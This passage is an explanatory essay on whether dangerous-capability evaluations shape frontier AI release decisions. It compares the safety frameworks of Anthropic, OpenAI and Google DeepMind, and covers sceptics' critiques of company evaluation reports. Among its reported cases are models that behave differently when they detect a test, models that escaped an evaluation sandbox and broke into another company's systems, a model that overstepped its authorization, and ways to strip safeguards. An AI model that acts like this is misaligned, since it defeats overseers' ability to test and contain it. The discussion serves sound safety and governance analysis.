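# Whether dangerous-capability evaluations of AI change release decisions

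## What these evaluations are and what a developer decides at release

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help people do, something that could cause severe harm. Developers run these tests on frontier models, the most capable of their day, and concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; attacks on computer systems; and AI research that a model carries out on its own. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have each published a safety framework, a set of rules linking the results to safeguards and release decisions. The rules are based on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that the company names in advance and at which it says it will act. A typical threshold is the ability to give people with only basic technical training significant help in making and using a weapon of mass destruction. People disagree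 about whether the results affect what companies release.

CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from a Washington think tank, counts a capability as dangerous only when it weakens a real constraint on a credible path to harm. A high score therefore does not by itself mean that a model is dangerous. For example, a model can explain uranium enrichment well, but it cannot supply the centrifuges, so the explanation is more useful to a state with a civilian nuclear industry than to a person working at home. The relevant measure is uplift, which is how much the model improves a person's success at a harmful task compared with the tools already available.

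### Four kinds of test

Question sets are the cheapest evaluations. Testers give the model a fixed list of questions, score the answers (usually by machine) and often compare the score with that of human experts. For example, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio developed the Virology Capabilities Test to find out whether models could help malicious people with dangerous virology. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, supported the work, according to its *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges*. A question set measures knowledge, which is only indirectly linked to actual harm. It also stops distinguishing between models once every new one scores close to full marks.

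Automated task tests measure whether a model can act on what it knows. The model receives tools and a goal and works through many steps, and then a program checks the outcome. In a "capture the flag" exercise, for instance, the model must break into a practice computer system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* notes that such exercises cover limited parts of a real attack. But a developer can finish a round of mostly automated tests within days.

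In expert red-teaming, specialists play the attacker. A biologist might pose as someone trying to obtain restricted materials, follow up on each answer, rephrase any request the model refuses, and then judge whether a real attacker would have made any progress. In a brief on biological tests, the Frontier Model Forum identifies this back-and-forth as what distinguishes red-teaming from a set of questions. Red-teaming can reveal risks that nobody thought to write a question about, but it requires specialists, who are scarce, and the result depends on their judgment.

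An uplift trial compares people who have the model with people who do not. Researchers might give one group of biology novices an AI model and another group only ordinary online resources, then set both groups the same laboratory-related tasks. Of the four kinds of evaluation, only this one measures uplift directly. The most realistic trials take place at a laboratory bench, as did a 153-person trial that CSIS mentions. Even these can overstate the risk, because the organisers give participants a clear goal and a working laboratory, which real attackers would have to find for themselves. A small trial can also understate it, because statistical noise can hide a real effect. The Frontier Model Forum calls these studies "extremely resource intensive" and doubts that running one for every model is feasible, or even insightful. It suggests running them periodically to gauge the risk from AI models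 in general.

Developers therefore do not run all four on every model. The Forum describes a sequence of stages, each meant to show that the model is below the threshold. A company first compares the new model with an older one that it has already judged safe. If the new one scores consistently lower, testing may end there. If not, testers look for bottlenecks, meaning skills that experts believe an attacker cannot do without, such as hands-on laboratory skills. If the model cannot supply a skill that the attacker lacks, the attacker cannot proceed. This stage takes from a few days to a couple of weeks for a model near a threshold. The company has strong grounds for simulating a large part of an attack only if no bottleneck remains. The Forum writes from its members' perspective and describes general practice, so its account is better evidence of what developers aim to do than of what any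 one of them did before a given release.

### Full ability, with the safeguards off

A low score can mean that the model lacks an ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. In capability elicitation, testers try to bring out abilities with better prompts, further training on the task (fine-tuning), tools such as a web browser, software that lets the model plan and retry, and more computing time per answer. After release, outsiders will try the same methods and keep finding new ones for months. The Forum therefore advises developers to leave a margin for better techniques or to treat a result as valid only for a limited time.

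How much effort is enough depends on who the likely attackers are and what resources they have. Frameworks tend to give little detail on this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer half marks on this point because its framework listed prompting, fine-tuning and tool use but offered no evidence that these match what attackers would do. Testing is also harder because some models can now distinguish a test from ordinary use and behave differently in each, according to the International AI Safety Report's press release, carried by the Australian news agency AAP as *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

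Safeguards are measures that limit misuse or theft of a model. They include training the model to refuse, vetting users, protecting the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and misuse classifiers, which are separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests or answers. Capability testers want refusals and classifiers removed, because a refusal is scored as if the model lacked the ability. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, add that attackers can get around safeguards by tricking the model with specially built prompts, retraining it through a fine-tuning service, or stealing the weights. Companies often train ability and refusal together, so the developer may have to make a version without refusals, called a "helpful-only" model, for testing.

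A second round of tests, with the safeguards on, shows how well they hold. Bowen and colleagues match the possible pairs of results to decisions:

| Safeguards off | Safeguards on | Release that the results support |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous ability | Refuses reliably | Probably safe through the developer's servers and as published weights |
| No dangerous ability | Refuses poorly | Perhaps safe now; stronger safeguards before a more capable model |
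| Dangerous ability | Refuses reliably | Perhaps safe through the developer's servers, with restrictions; no access to the weights |
| Dangerous ability | Refuses poorly | None until the safeguards improve |

Neither column is certain, because testers may not have drawn out the model's full ability and someone may later find a new way around its refusals. But the table shows that a finding of dangerous ability need not stop a release. A company that finds such ability and then releases the model behind strong safeguards may have acted on the result, and a list of launch dates alone would not show this.

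### The decisions open to a developer

Between releasing a model to everyone and shelving it, a developer has a range of choices:

- General release opens the model to the public, through an app or through an API, a connection by which customers' software sends requests to the developer's servers.
- Release with added safeguards opens it just as widely, behind new classifiers or stricter checks on users. A developer may do this as precautionary treatment, applying a threshold's safeguards because it cannot rule the threshold out, without having found that the model reached it.
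- Restricted release gives access to selected users only. Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 and until June let only a small group of partners in cyber defence use them, as Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports.
- Delay puts off the launch while the company tests further or repairs its safeguards.
- Withholding means that the company has no plan to release the model at all.
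- Publishing the weights lets anyone download the model, run it and retrain it.
- Limits on internal deployment restrict what the company's own staff and systems may do with the model, whether or not the public ever sees it.

Unlike other forms of release, publishing a model's weights is irreversible. A developer that serves a model from its own computers can tighten a classifier or switch the model off, but copies of published weights stay in circulation. The makers of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 eventually withdrew it after people found that it could produce child sexual abuse material, but it still circulates widely, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*. Users can also remove the safeguards from published models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore recommends that developers estimate, before building a model, how much more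 dangerous it would be without its safeguards, and cites evidence that this gap widens as models grow. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) places worst-case testing, including deliberate retraining for harm, before release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tying each step towards openness to concrete, testable criteria and deferring release if a model fails them.

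Internal deployment matters because some harms can occur before a model is released. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models under an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. No decision about public release could have prevented that. Developers can also keep using a model they withhold from the public. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a model that Anthropic had no plans to release but used heavily for coding and generating data.

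### Signs that a result changed a decision

The people who run the evaluations usually don't make the release decision. In the arrangement the Frontier Model Forum describes, a designated executive or group receives the results, weighs them against the company's other priorities, and takes formal responsibility for the remaining risk. Outsiders rarely see this step, but five signs help them infer from public information whether a result affected the decision.

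If a company makes an if-then commitment beforehand (if a model reaches this threshold, this measure follows), anyone can compare its later decision with the rule. The comparison is less useful when the threshold is vague, because almost any decision will fit it. Some developers also write down their test methods and scoring before they begin, which makes it harder to adjust the pass mark afterwards. The Forum thinks fixing these in advance is sometimes undesirable in such a new field, because testers often discover an experiment's flaws only while running it.

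Timing is the strictest sign of whether a result changed a release decision, because a result that arrived after the decision cannot have caused it. This excludes some detailed tests, which developers sometimes run alongside a limited release. In other cases there may be no result at all. When the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its v3.2 model in December 2025, the publication Transformer found no mention of pre-release safety tests in the accompanying document, though the company may have run some without reporting them.

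Companies usually give a reason for a delay. A reason that names a test result is better evidence that testing affected the decision than a general appeal to safety, and it shows which kind of result mattered. OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within the limits of its authorization, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. That is a finding about the model's behaviour, not a dangerous-capability score. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced two delays in November 2026. The company had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers fell short of the standard it wanted, Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. It had also delayed the early training of its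 next model by six weeks, but in Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* Amodei denies that any safety or security risk prompted this. Of Anthropic's two delays, only the first was based on a test result, and that result concerned the safeguards.

A company can fake a stated reason for a release decision more easily than it can fake a difference in how it treats high- and low-scoring models. If it releases its lower-scoring model freely and puts its higher-scoring one behind new safeguards, the score is a plausible cause. Other differences between the models always complicate the comparison, though. The higher-scoring model is usually also newer and more expensive to run, and a company short of computing power might limit access to it anyway.

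Finally, the developer may have made a sacrifice. Amodei said Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" during the months it held Mythos back, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, claims more broadly that Anthropic has given up revenue for its mission at many points. He has an interest in being believed. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, grants that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, but adds that at other times it does not, or that circumstances force its hand in ways outsiders cannot easily see. A sacrifice counts as evidence only if the company could have avoided it, and even then it does not show which test result, if any, the company was acting on.

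### Unchanged and unchangeable decisions

Suppose a developer tests a model, finds it far below the threshold, and releases it on the planned day. The release still depended on the evaluation if a high score would have led the company to wait or add safeguards, even though the actual result changed nothing. In the same way, the decision to go ahead with an operation can depend on a blood test that comes back normal.

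If no score would have changed what the company did, however, the test's value of information for that decision is zero. Value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from learning the result first. The company may have had nobody with the authority to move the launch date, or the weights may already have been public. Everyone may also have known the score in advance, as happens with a worn-out question set.

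Whether or not an evaluation affected the release decision, outsiders see the company publish a test report and launch the model. To tell the difference, they need to know what the company would have done if the score had been different. A rule the company stated beforehand is some evidence of this, but it is stronger evidence if a related model scored higher and the company treated it differently.

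Once a company has added safeguards as a precaution, because it could not rule out that its model crosses the threshold, a later uplift trial that confirms the danger changes nothing. The trial can still matter if it shows so little uplift that the company relaxes the safeguards, or so much that they no longer suffice. It may also affect decisions about other models. The Forum notes that realistic trials can help calibrate cheaper tests by showing what score on a question set corresponds to real help for an attacker. A trial that could not have changed one release may therefore set the pass mark for the next, so whether an evaluation could have changed anything depends on which decision is being considered.

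## The case that evaluations govern releases through rules set in advance

Developers who say that test results govern their releases argue mainly that the rules come first. The company sets a threshold, and the measure it will take if a model reaches it, before it has a model to test. Anyone inside the company who then wants to launch despite the result has to argue for breaking a promise.

Without a rule set in advance, a company has to decide whether to release a model while under pressure to launch it. Suppose a company has spent months training a model, and a competitor plans to launch within weeks. Then the company's biologists report that the model gives novices real help with a pathogen. Executives have to weigh a harm that may never happen against revenue they will certainly lose if they delay, and they can point to flaws in every test. A company that wrote its rule a year earlier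 made the choice when no launch depended on it. It can still break or rewrite the rule, but employees, journalists and regulators can then compare the old text with the new one.

An if-then commitment also affects what a company does before the test. If it cannot release a model above the threshold without certain safeguards, it has a commercial reason to build them early. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, counts this "forcing function" among the policy's past successes. It adds that safety work needs several teams to cooperate and "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". Anthropic is judging its own policy, but the mechanism is plausible, and it would work even if no model ever failed a test.

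Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, adds the political argument that people who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can still agree on what to do if it does. Someone who thinks it will be decades before a model can help with a biological weapon gives up little by promising strong safeguards for any model that can.

All this depends on the company keeping its word. Amodei writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back when something looks wrong. A voluntary framework makes it harder for a company to back out of holding a model back, but doesn't force it to comply.

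### From a research proposal to company rules

Shevlane and colleagues (2023), who included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, set out the underlying idea in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. They proposed testing models both for dangerous capabilities and for their tendency to use those capabilities harmfully. Developers would use the results to decide whether to continue training, whether and how to deploy, what to tell outsiders and how well to guard the weights. Under the paper's deliberately pessimistic rule of thumb, developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues harmful ends itself. They should deploy such a model only with very strong controls.

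That proposal told developers what to take into account. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) set out what they would do after a bad result. When a model failed a set of dangerous-capability evaluations, its developer would pause certain research and development and notify other developers, who would pause related work. The developers would then study the dangerous ability, put precautions in place, and resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds. Alaga and Schuett considered several ways of getting companies to comply, from public pressure to a legal duty, and warned that competitors who agree to stop work together may breach competition law.

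If companies pause together, the one with the worrying result does not fall behind. The frameworks that developers later adopted lacked that protection because each company wrote rules for itself. Anthropic published its first version in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation organisation METR, compares twelve such documents and lists capability thresholds first among the elements they share.

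The rules have since begun to take competitors into account again. Anthropic explains its 2026 rewrite as a response to a collective action problem, in which the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace if one developer paused while others continued. It therefore now separates what it will do regardless of other developers from what it recommends for the whole industry.

### How a result becomes a decision

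This section compares version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). OpenAI said in August 2026 it planned to revise its framework, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, but the company still classified a model under the existing thresholds that September.

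| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Own staff, with outside parties as appropriate | Own staff, with outside experts for some deeper tests | Own staff, with outside parties where required or appropriate |
| When | Risk report every three to six months; separate analysis on deploying a significantly more capable model | Before deploying a new frontier model or a major upgrade | Throughout a model's life |
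| What counts as reaching a threshold | The company's judgment of all the evidence | A judgment by internal safety leaders, prompted by preset scores | An internal assessment, prompted by early-warning tests |
| What must follow | Set protections for some thresholds; a published case that benefits justify the risks; delay in certain competitive situations | High: safeguards before deployment. Critical: safeguards during development as well | A reviewed safety case before external launch |
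| Who signs | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate | An internal governance body |
| Who may overrule | Board and an independent trust must approve if the case leans heavily on competitors' risks | Board of directors | Internal bodies, with limited outside accountability |

#### Testing and timing

OpenAI starts with automated evaluations, which are quick enough to run for frequent releases. It decides in advance which scores indicate that a model may have reached a capability threshold. A model that exceeds those scores can then undergo slower and more expensive testing, such as expert red-teaming. Google DeepMind's early-warning evaluations serve a similar purpose. They have to flag a model while it is still some distance below the threshold, because it can improve between rounds of testing.

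Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months covering all its publicly deployed models and some that it uses only internally. When it deploys a new model between reports, it must publish a separate analysis at the same time if it judges the model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. If it judges that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of that judgment.

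#### Deciding that a model has reached a threshold

All three companies describe an ability in advance, then have experts judge whether the evidence fits the description, rather than relying on a score alone. OpenAI's staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of internal safety leaders, which can order more tests or conclude that the model has reached a capability level. Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels, and in April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels in certain domains. It describes its wider assessment as including "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" (Google DeepMind, 2025).

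Anthropic defines its thresholds in specific terms. Its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons covers help given to people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree. A model reaches the higher threshold, for novel weapons, if a well-funded team could use it instead of recruiting one of the few hundred specialists with the necessary expertise. For automated AI research, Anthropic asks whether its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or whether automation has plausibly helped double the rate of AI progress.

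Anthropic settles only the description of a threshold in advance. It says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed one. So the strongest version of the argument, in which the result triggers the measure, describes an ideal. In practice, people inside the company interpret the result first, while under commercial pressure. Still, a panel that has to decide whether a model can replace a scarce weapons specialist has less discretion than one that decides whether the model seems safe enough.

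#### What the company must then do

OpenAI's High and Critical levels come closest to the original if-then form. A model is High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open unprecedented ones. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires systems at High to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm before they are deployed". Systems at Critical also need safeguards that "sufficiently minimize associated risks during development".

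OpenAI's obligations begin earlier after a Critical finding than after a High one. After a High finding, OpenAI can continue developing the model under tighter security, but it can't launch the model until the safeguards are ready. After a Critical finding, the framework directs OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet the Critical standard, because the unfinished model is dangerous whether or not the company intends to release it. In cybersecurity, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a Critical model as one that, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown flaws and turn them into working attacks on many well-defended targets without step-by-step human direction. Such a model could do damage from inside a test environment.

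Google DeepMind's procedure relies on a safety case, a structured argument that the company has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Once a model reaches a relevant Critical Capability Level, reviewers examine the safety case before an external launch. For some thresholds in AI research, they also examine it before large-scale internal use. The procedure does not prescribe specific safeguards, so the company can adopt better methods as they appear, but outsiders have less to check.

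Anthropic has gone further in this direction. For models that could help make known chemical or biological weapons, it still specifies protections: misuse classifiers at least as robust as its first generation, controls on the trusted users it exempts from them, red-teaming, and measures against theft of the weights. For models that could help make novel ones, it promises to extend protections of at least that strength to more uses and to brief policymakers on the most worrying routes to harm. It recommends a considerably more demanding standard for the industry at this level, under which even well-funded attackers should be unlikely to get around the safeguards reliably or to cause a catastrophe with stolen weights. Anthropic says it cannot commit to those recommendations unilaterally.

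Anthropic commits to delay in two situations, both involving models past its threshold for automated AI research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second situation, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It must then match their level of protection, and delay until it does. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but it does not commit to doing so.

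Elsewhere the results feed into an argument that Anthropic must publish, setting out the evidence, estimating the risk that remains after safeguards, and explaining whether the benefits justify that risk. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the part on misaligned models builds on eight claims, the first being that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. That part also covers the company's review of models before internal deployment. Having to give reasons constrains a company less than having to install a safeguard, because determined managers can usually find reasons. However, at least 200 employees must receive the unredacted report, so a weak argument would reach many expert readers, who can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously.

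#### Who signs and who can overrule

At Anthropic, internal experts draft the Risk Report and collect criticism from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors, are normally told of the decision afterward. They must explicitly approve it if the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to dangers other developers already create.

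The trust can also ask for an external review. Anthropic must commission one even without a request if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and leaves out so much that outsiders could not judge its conclusions. The reviewers may publish their disagreements, but they cannot stop a release. They receive the report up to a week after the board does and have 30 days to comment.

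OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the capability results and the proposed safeguards, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision. The framework also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first conclude that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must disclose the change publicly.

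Google DeepMind leaves approval to internal governance bodies. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework gave the company's AGI Safety Council as an example. The independent commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes much of the latest update but calls its new governance section "thin" and notes that the framework still relies on internal judgment.

In all three companies, the person or body responsible for the launch also decides whether the rule permits it. Supporters of the frameworks can reply that companies handle most serious risks this way, and that an executive who has to sign a document is easier to hold accountable afterwards. This reply is somewhat convincing when the document is public and the rule is specific. OpenAI's rule for High models meets those conditions better than Anthropic's general weighing of benefits against risks.

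### Ruling a threshold out

Developers usually try to show that a model is below a threshold, because this is far easier than showing that it is above. To prove that a model lets novices make a biological weapon, researchers would have to watch novices make one. They can use harmless substitutes, but these trials are slow and their results can be disputed. Showing that a model is below the threshold can take an afternoon, if it repeatedly fails at easier versions of a step that every plausible attacker needs help with.

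Failing an easy test is strong evidence that a model lacks the dangerous ability, provided the testers tried hard enough to bring it out. Passing shows only that the test can no longer rule the ability out. As models improve, they pass more of the easy tests, and a developer can reach a point where it can't prove that its model is either safe or dangerous.

Developers also want a margin in case better elicitation later reveals more capability. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from May 2025 to February 2026, allowed release under ordinary safeguards only if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. That distance has proved difficult to set. An early version of the policy specified a buffer equivalent to a sixfold increase in scale, but Anthropic (2026) concedes on its policy history page that its techniques could not predict such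 a buffer with confidence.

A developer that cannot rule out that its model has crossed a threshold can wait, run a harder test, or apply the threshold's safeguards as a precaution. A simple calculation often favours the precaution. The safeguards are worth applying if *pL* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the probability that the model is over the threshold, *L* is the expected loss the safeguards would prevent if it is, and *c* is their cost. If *L* is a thousand times *c*, any probability above 0.1 per cent is enough. Another test can change the decision only if it could bring *p* below *c*/*L*, and few tests are precise enough to do that when the losses are catastrophic.

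But classifiers block some legitimate work, and monitoring uses computing power that the company could sell. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 per cent in computing overhead. A company that pays for this monitoring without proof of danger is acting on the test result, since a clear pass would have saved it the money.

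Testing continues when a developer treats a model as dangerous as a precaution. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to run a follow-up assessment while it upgraded its safeguards, to confirm that the model did not also need the next level of protection. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity for its forthcoming model Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused activities involving the model that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI continued testing, and compared this approach with the one it took to biology in 2025. On 1 September it concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

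Even this kind of precaution is hard to apply to some thresholds, because the evidence is mostly opinion. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out confidently was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. So it also published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage work, which it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than the previous one.

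Anthropic's duties to delay and to commission an external review apply only if the company *concludes* that a model crosses the automated-research threshold. They do not apply if it merely cannot rule this out. This gap in the current rules lets a company that remains uncertain keep putting off obligations that depend on a formal finding, even if it adds other safeguards as a precaution. OpenAI's announcement about Astra shows that a developer can tighten its controls before reaching a finding, but Anthropic's rules do not require it to take on these two duties that early.

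### What should be visible if the view is right

If rules set in advance govern releases, a company should treat models on different sides of a threshold differently. The best comparison is between two models that it released at about the same time under the same rule. The model below the threshold should launch with ordinary protections. A model above the threshold, or one that the company cannot confidently place below it, should have the extra safeguards in place at launch. If those safeguards are not ready, the company should delay the launch. At OpenAI, a Critical finding should also change what staff may do with a model before anyone outside the company has access to it.

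Google DeepMind's record will be harder to interpret, because the company says it applies some protections before models reach its thresholds. Strong safeguards on a model below a threshold are consistent with its rule, so the useful evidence would be a further change once the model crosses the threshold. For Anthropic, the view's most specific prediction is about chemical and biological weapons, where the policy still names protections. For automated research, the view predicts a delay only in the competitive situations the policy describes, and outsiders may be unable to tell whether Anthropic believes it is in one.

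If this view is right, a company should also act on evaluation results when they are inconvenient. A high-scoring model that launches on schedule with the same protections as a related low-scoring model would count heavily against the view. So would a company raising a threshold shortly after a model reaches it, unless the company can cite evidence, independent of the launch, that the old threshold was wrong.

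## The case that results change nothing

If rules set in advance govern releases, an outsider should be able to trace how a model's test scores, compared with a threshold, led to the company's decision. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, tried this with the reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published by June 2025, and mostly could not do it. The scores often looked high, but the companies concluded that their models were not too dangerous, usually without explaining why. In *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, Stein-Perlman, who writes the blog AI Lab Watch, calls his site "approximately the only analysis" of such tests that he knows of.

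In a comment under the June article, he went further, saying he did not expect companies' results "to affect their safeguards or training/deployment decisions much in practice", partly because he considers their safety frameworks weak or vague. He also doubted that the results help governments much. He said he had no particular conclusion and granted that good evaluations are better than nothing. A reader, M. Y. Zuo, replied that the reasoning seemed circular, since someone has to decide what counts as a good evaluation. The worry is fair, because a company that dislikes a result can say the evaluation was a bad one.

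Sceptics can build a stronger argument than Stein-Perlman did. A company that never says which result would stop a release can treat a high score as inconclusive and a low score as reassuring, and release the model either way. The test then has no value for that decision, however carefully the testers ran it.

### OpenAI's o3 and the biology threshold

The best-documented example is o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025. In OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025), the document that accompanied the release, the company described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Crossing that line would have put o3 at the High level of OpenAI's framework. The company's Safety Advisory Group determined that o3 had not reached High, so the framework did not require a report on safeguards, though OpenAI says it deployed significant protections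 anyway. Its biological assessment drew on four tests:

| Test | Result for o3 |
|---|---|
| Long-form questions on five stages of making a biological weapon | Without refusals, above 20% at every stage; OpenAI called the test close to saturation |
| 350 multiple-choice questions on virology experiments that went wrong | Above the human average of 40%, as was the older GPT-4o |
| 108 open-ended questions on faulty laboratory protocols | Below the experts' consensus score of 54%; only a version with web browsing and no refusals beat the median expert's 42% |
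| Multiple-choice questions on knowledge that specialists rarely write down | Below the experts' consensus score of 80%; above the 63% that marks the 80th percentile of PhD experts |

Stein-Perlman summarised the last three results by saying that o3 matched or substantially beat experts. That is right for the virology questions but too strong for the other two, where the answer depends on which experts o3 is compared with. His main objection still holds, because OpenAI did not say which comparison mattered or what score would have put o3 over the threshold.

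OpenAI could answer that its High threshold concerns novices making a real weapon, which would take laboratory skills that a written test leaves out. A model could then beat experts on written tests and still be below the threshold. But if no written score could show that a model had crossed it, the four tests seem useful only for clearing models that did badly. OpenAI also described its results as a lower bound on what the model could do, so o3 may have been closer to the threshold than its scores implied.

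The format of a test can affect the score as much as the model does. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, point out that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 per cent on the virology questions when OpenAI used a version with one correct choice per question. When SecureBio, which wrote the test, required both models to pick out every correct choice, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35. SecureBio published that method after the o3 report, so OpenAI could hardly have followed it. Still, the easier format had hidden progress in the area where OpenAI was closest to its threshold.

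OpenAI's cybersecurity conclusion had better support, but this came from an outside test rather than OpenAI's own criterion. OpenAI said that o3 could not "sufficiently succeed" in professional-level capture-the-flag exercises. Given 12 attempts at each, o3 completed 59 per cent of them, and OpenAI did not say what share would be sufficient. Stein-Perlman adds that another OpenAI system, Deep Research, had reached 70 per cent without being classed as dangerous. In the outside test, run by the security firm Pattern Labs, o3 solved 7 of 13 medium challenges and none of the 4 hard ones. The firm concluded that o3 would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker.

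### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind said that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not "consistently or completely" help a would-be attacker through the key bottlenecks in making a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It mentioned open-ended red-teaming but reported only six multiple-choice tests, and compared the model with earlier Gemini models rather than with people. Reed and colleagues added human scores from other publications. Gemini beat experts on three of the tests, and its scores were plausibly within the margin of error of theirs on the other three. On one test, the experts had taken a harder version. These comparisons make the company's conclusion much less obvious than it looked, though they do not prove it wrong.

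Stein-Perlman found Google DeepMind's cybersecurity scores low enough to support the company's conclusion, although it had not said what would change that conclusion. Its reporting was also better on tests of whether a model can evade oversight. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) credits the company with a high level of detail on these tests and notes that it released them publicly.

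Anthropic's decisions in May 2025 are awkward for the sceptics. It said that Claude Opus 4 might have dangerous biological abilities and released it with stronger protections, but judged that the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 did not need them. One would expect this difference if results mattered. Stein-Perlman complains that Anthropic did not show how it drew the line. The company repeatedly observed that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, but both could still be dangerous. Noosphere89, a commenter, was also puzzled that Anthropic had separated the two, but found its high thresholds defensible. He reasoned that current tests require little long-term memory or learning, so they may overstate how useful a model is in practice.

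Some of Anthropic's thresholds were hard to interpret. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) examines the company's trial of AI help with acquiring bioweapons, in which people using only the internet scored 25 per cent. Anthropic set the threshold for significant additional risk at five times that baseline, or 125 per cent, which is impossible if the scale stops at 100. Anthropic did not say whether it does. On cyber tests, it reported that Opus 4 did "generally" better on three practice networks than Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had already passed two of them, but it did not give Opus 4's result.

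### No stated result that would change the answer

Reed and colleagues checked the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, a checklist for reporting chemical and biological question sets. In most cases two of them graded each test separately, all three settled disagreements, and they sent the results to the companies for comment. Between them, the three reports at least partly met 16 of 23 criteria. None stated what result would disprove its conclusion about the model, gave an example question, or gave full details of how the testers had tried to draw out the model's ability.

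The comparison is somewhat harsh, because the checklist appeared after the reports and excludes uplift trials and red-teaming, which may have influenced the companies' decisions more. But the researchers picked these reports because they were among the most detailed available. If even these reports named no disconfirming result, sceptics have reason to doubt that the companies had one in mind.

Shivam, a reader of Stein-Perlman's article, proposed agreeing beforehand that any model that passes a given test of general ability counts as able to help with an attack. Companies want their models to score high on ability and low on danger, so this rule would remove the temptation to test for danger less thoroughly. It would also treat some harmless models as dangerous, because general ability does not always remove the constraints that stop an attacker. Stein-Perlman himself asks only that companies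 say how they interpret their results and what would change their minds.

### Saturated tests and missing reports

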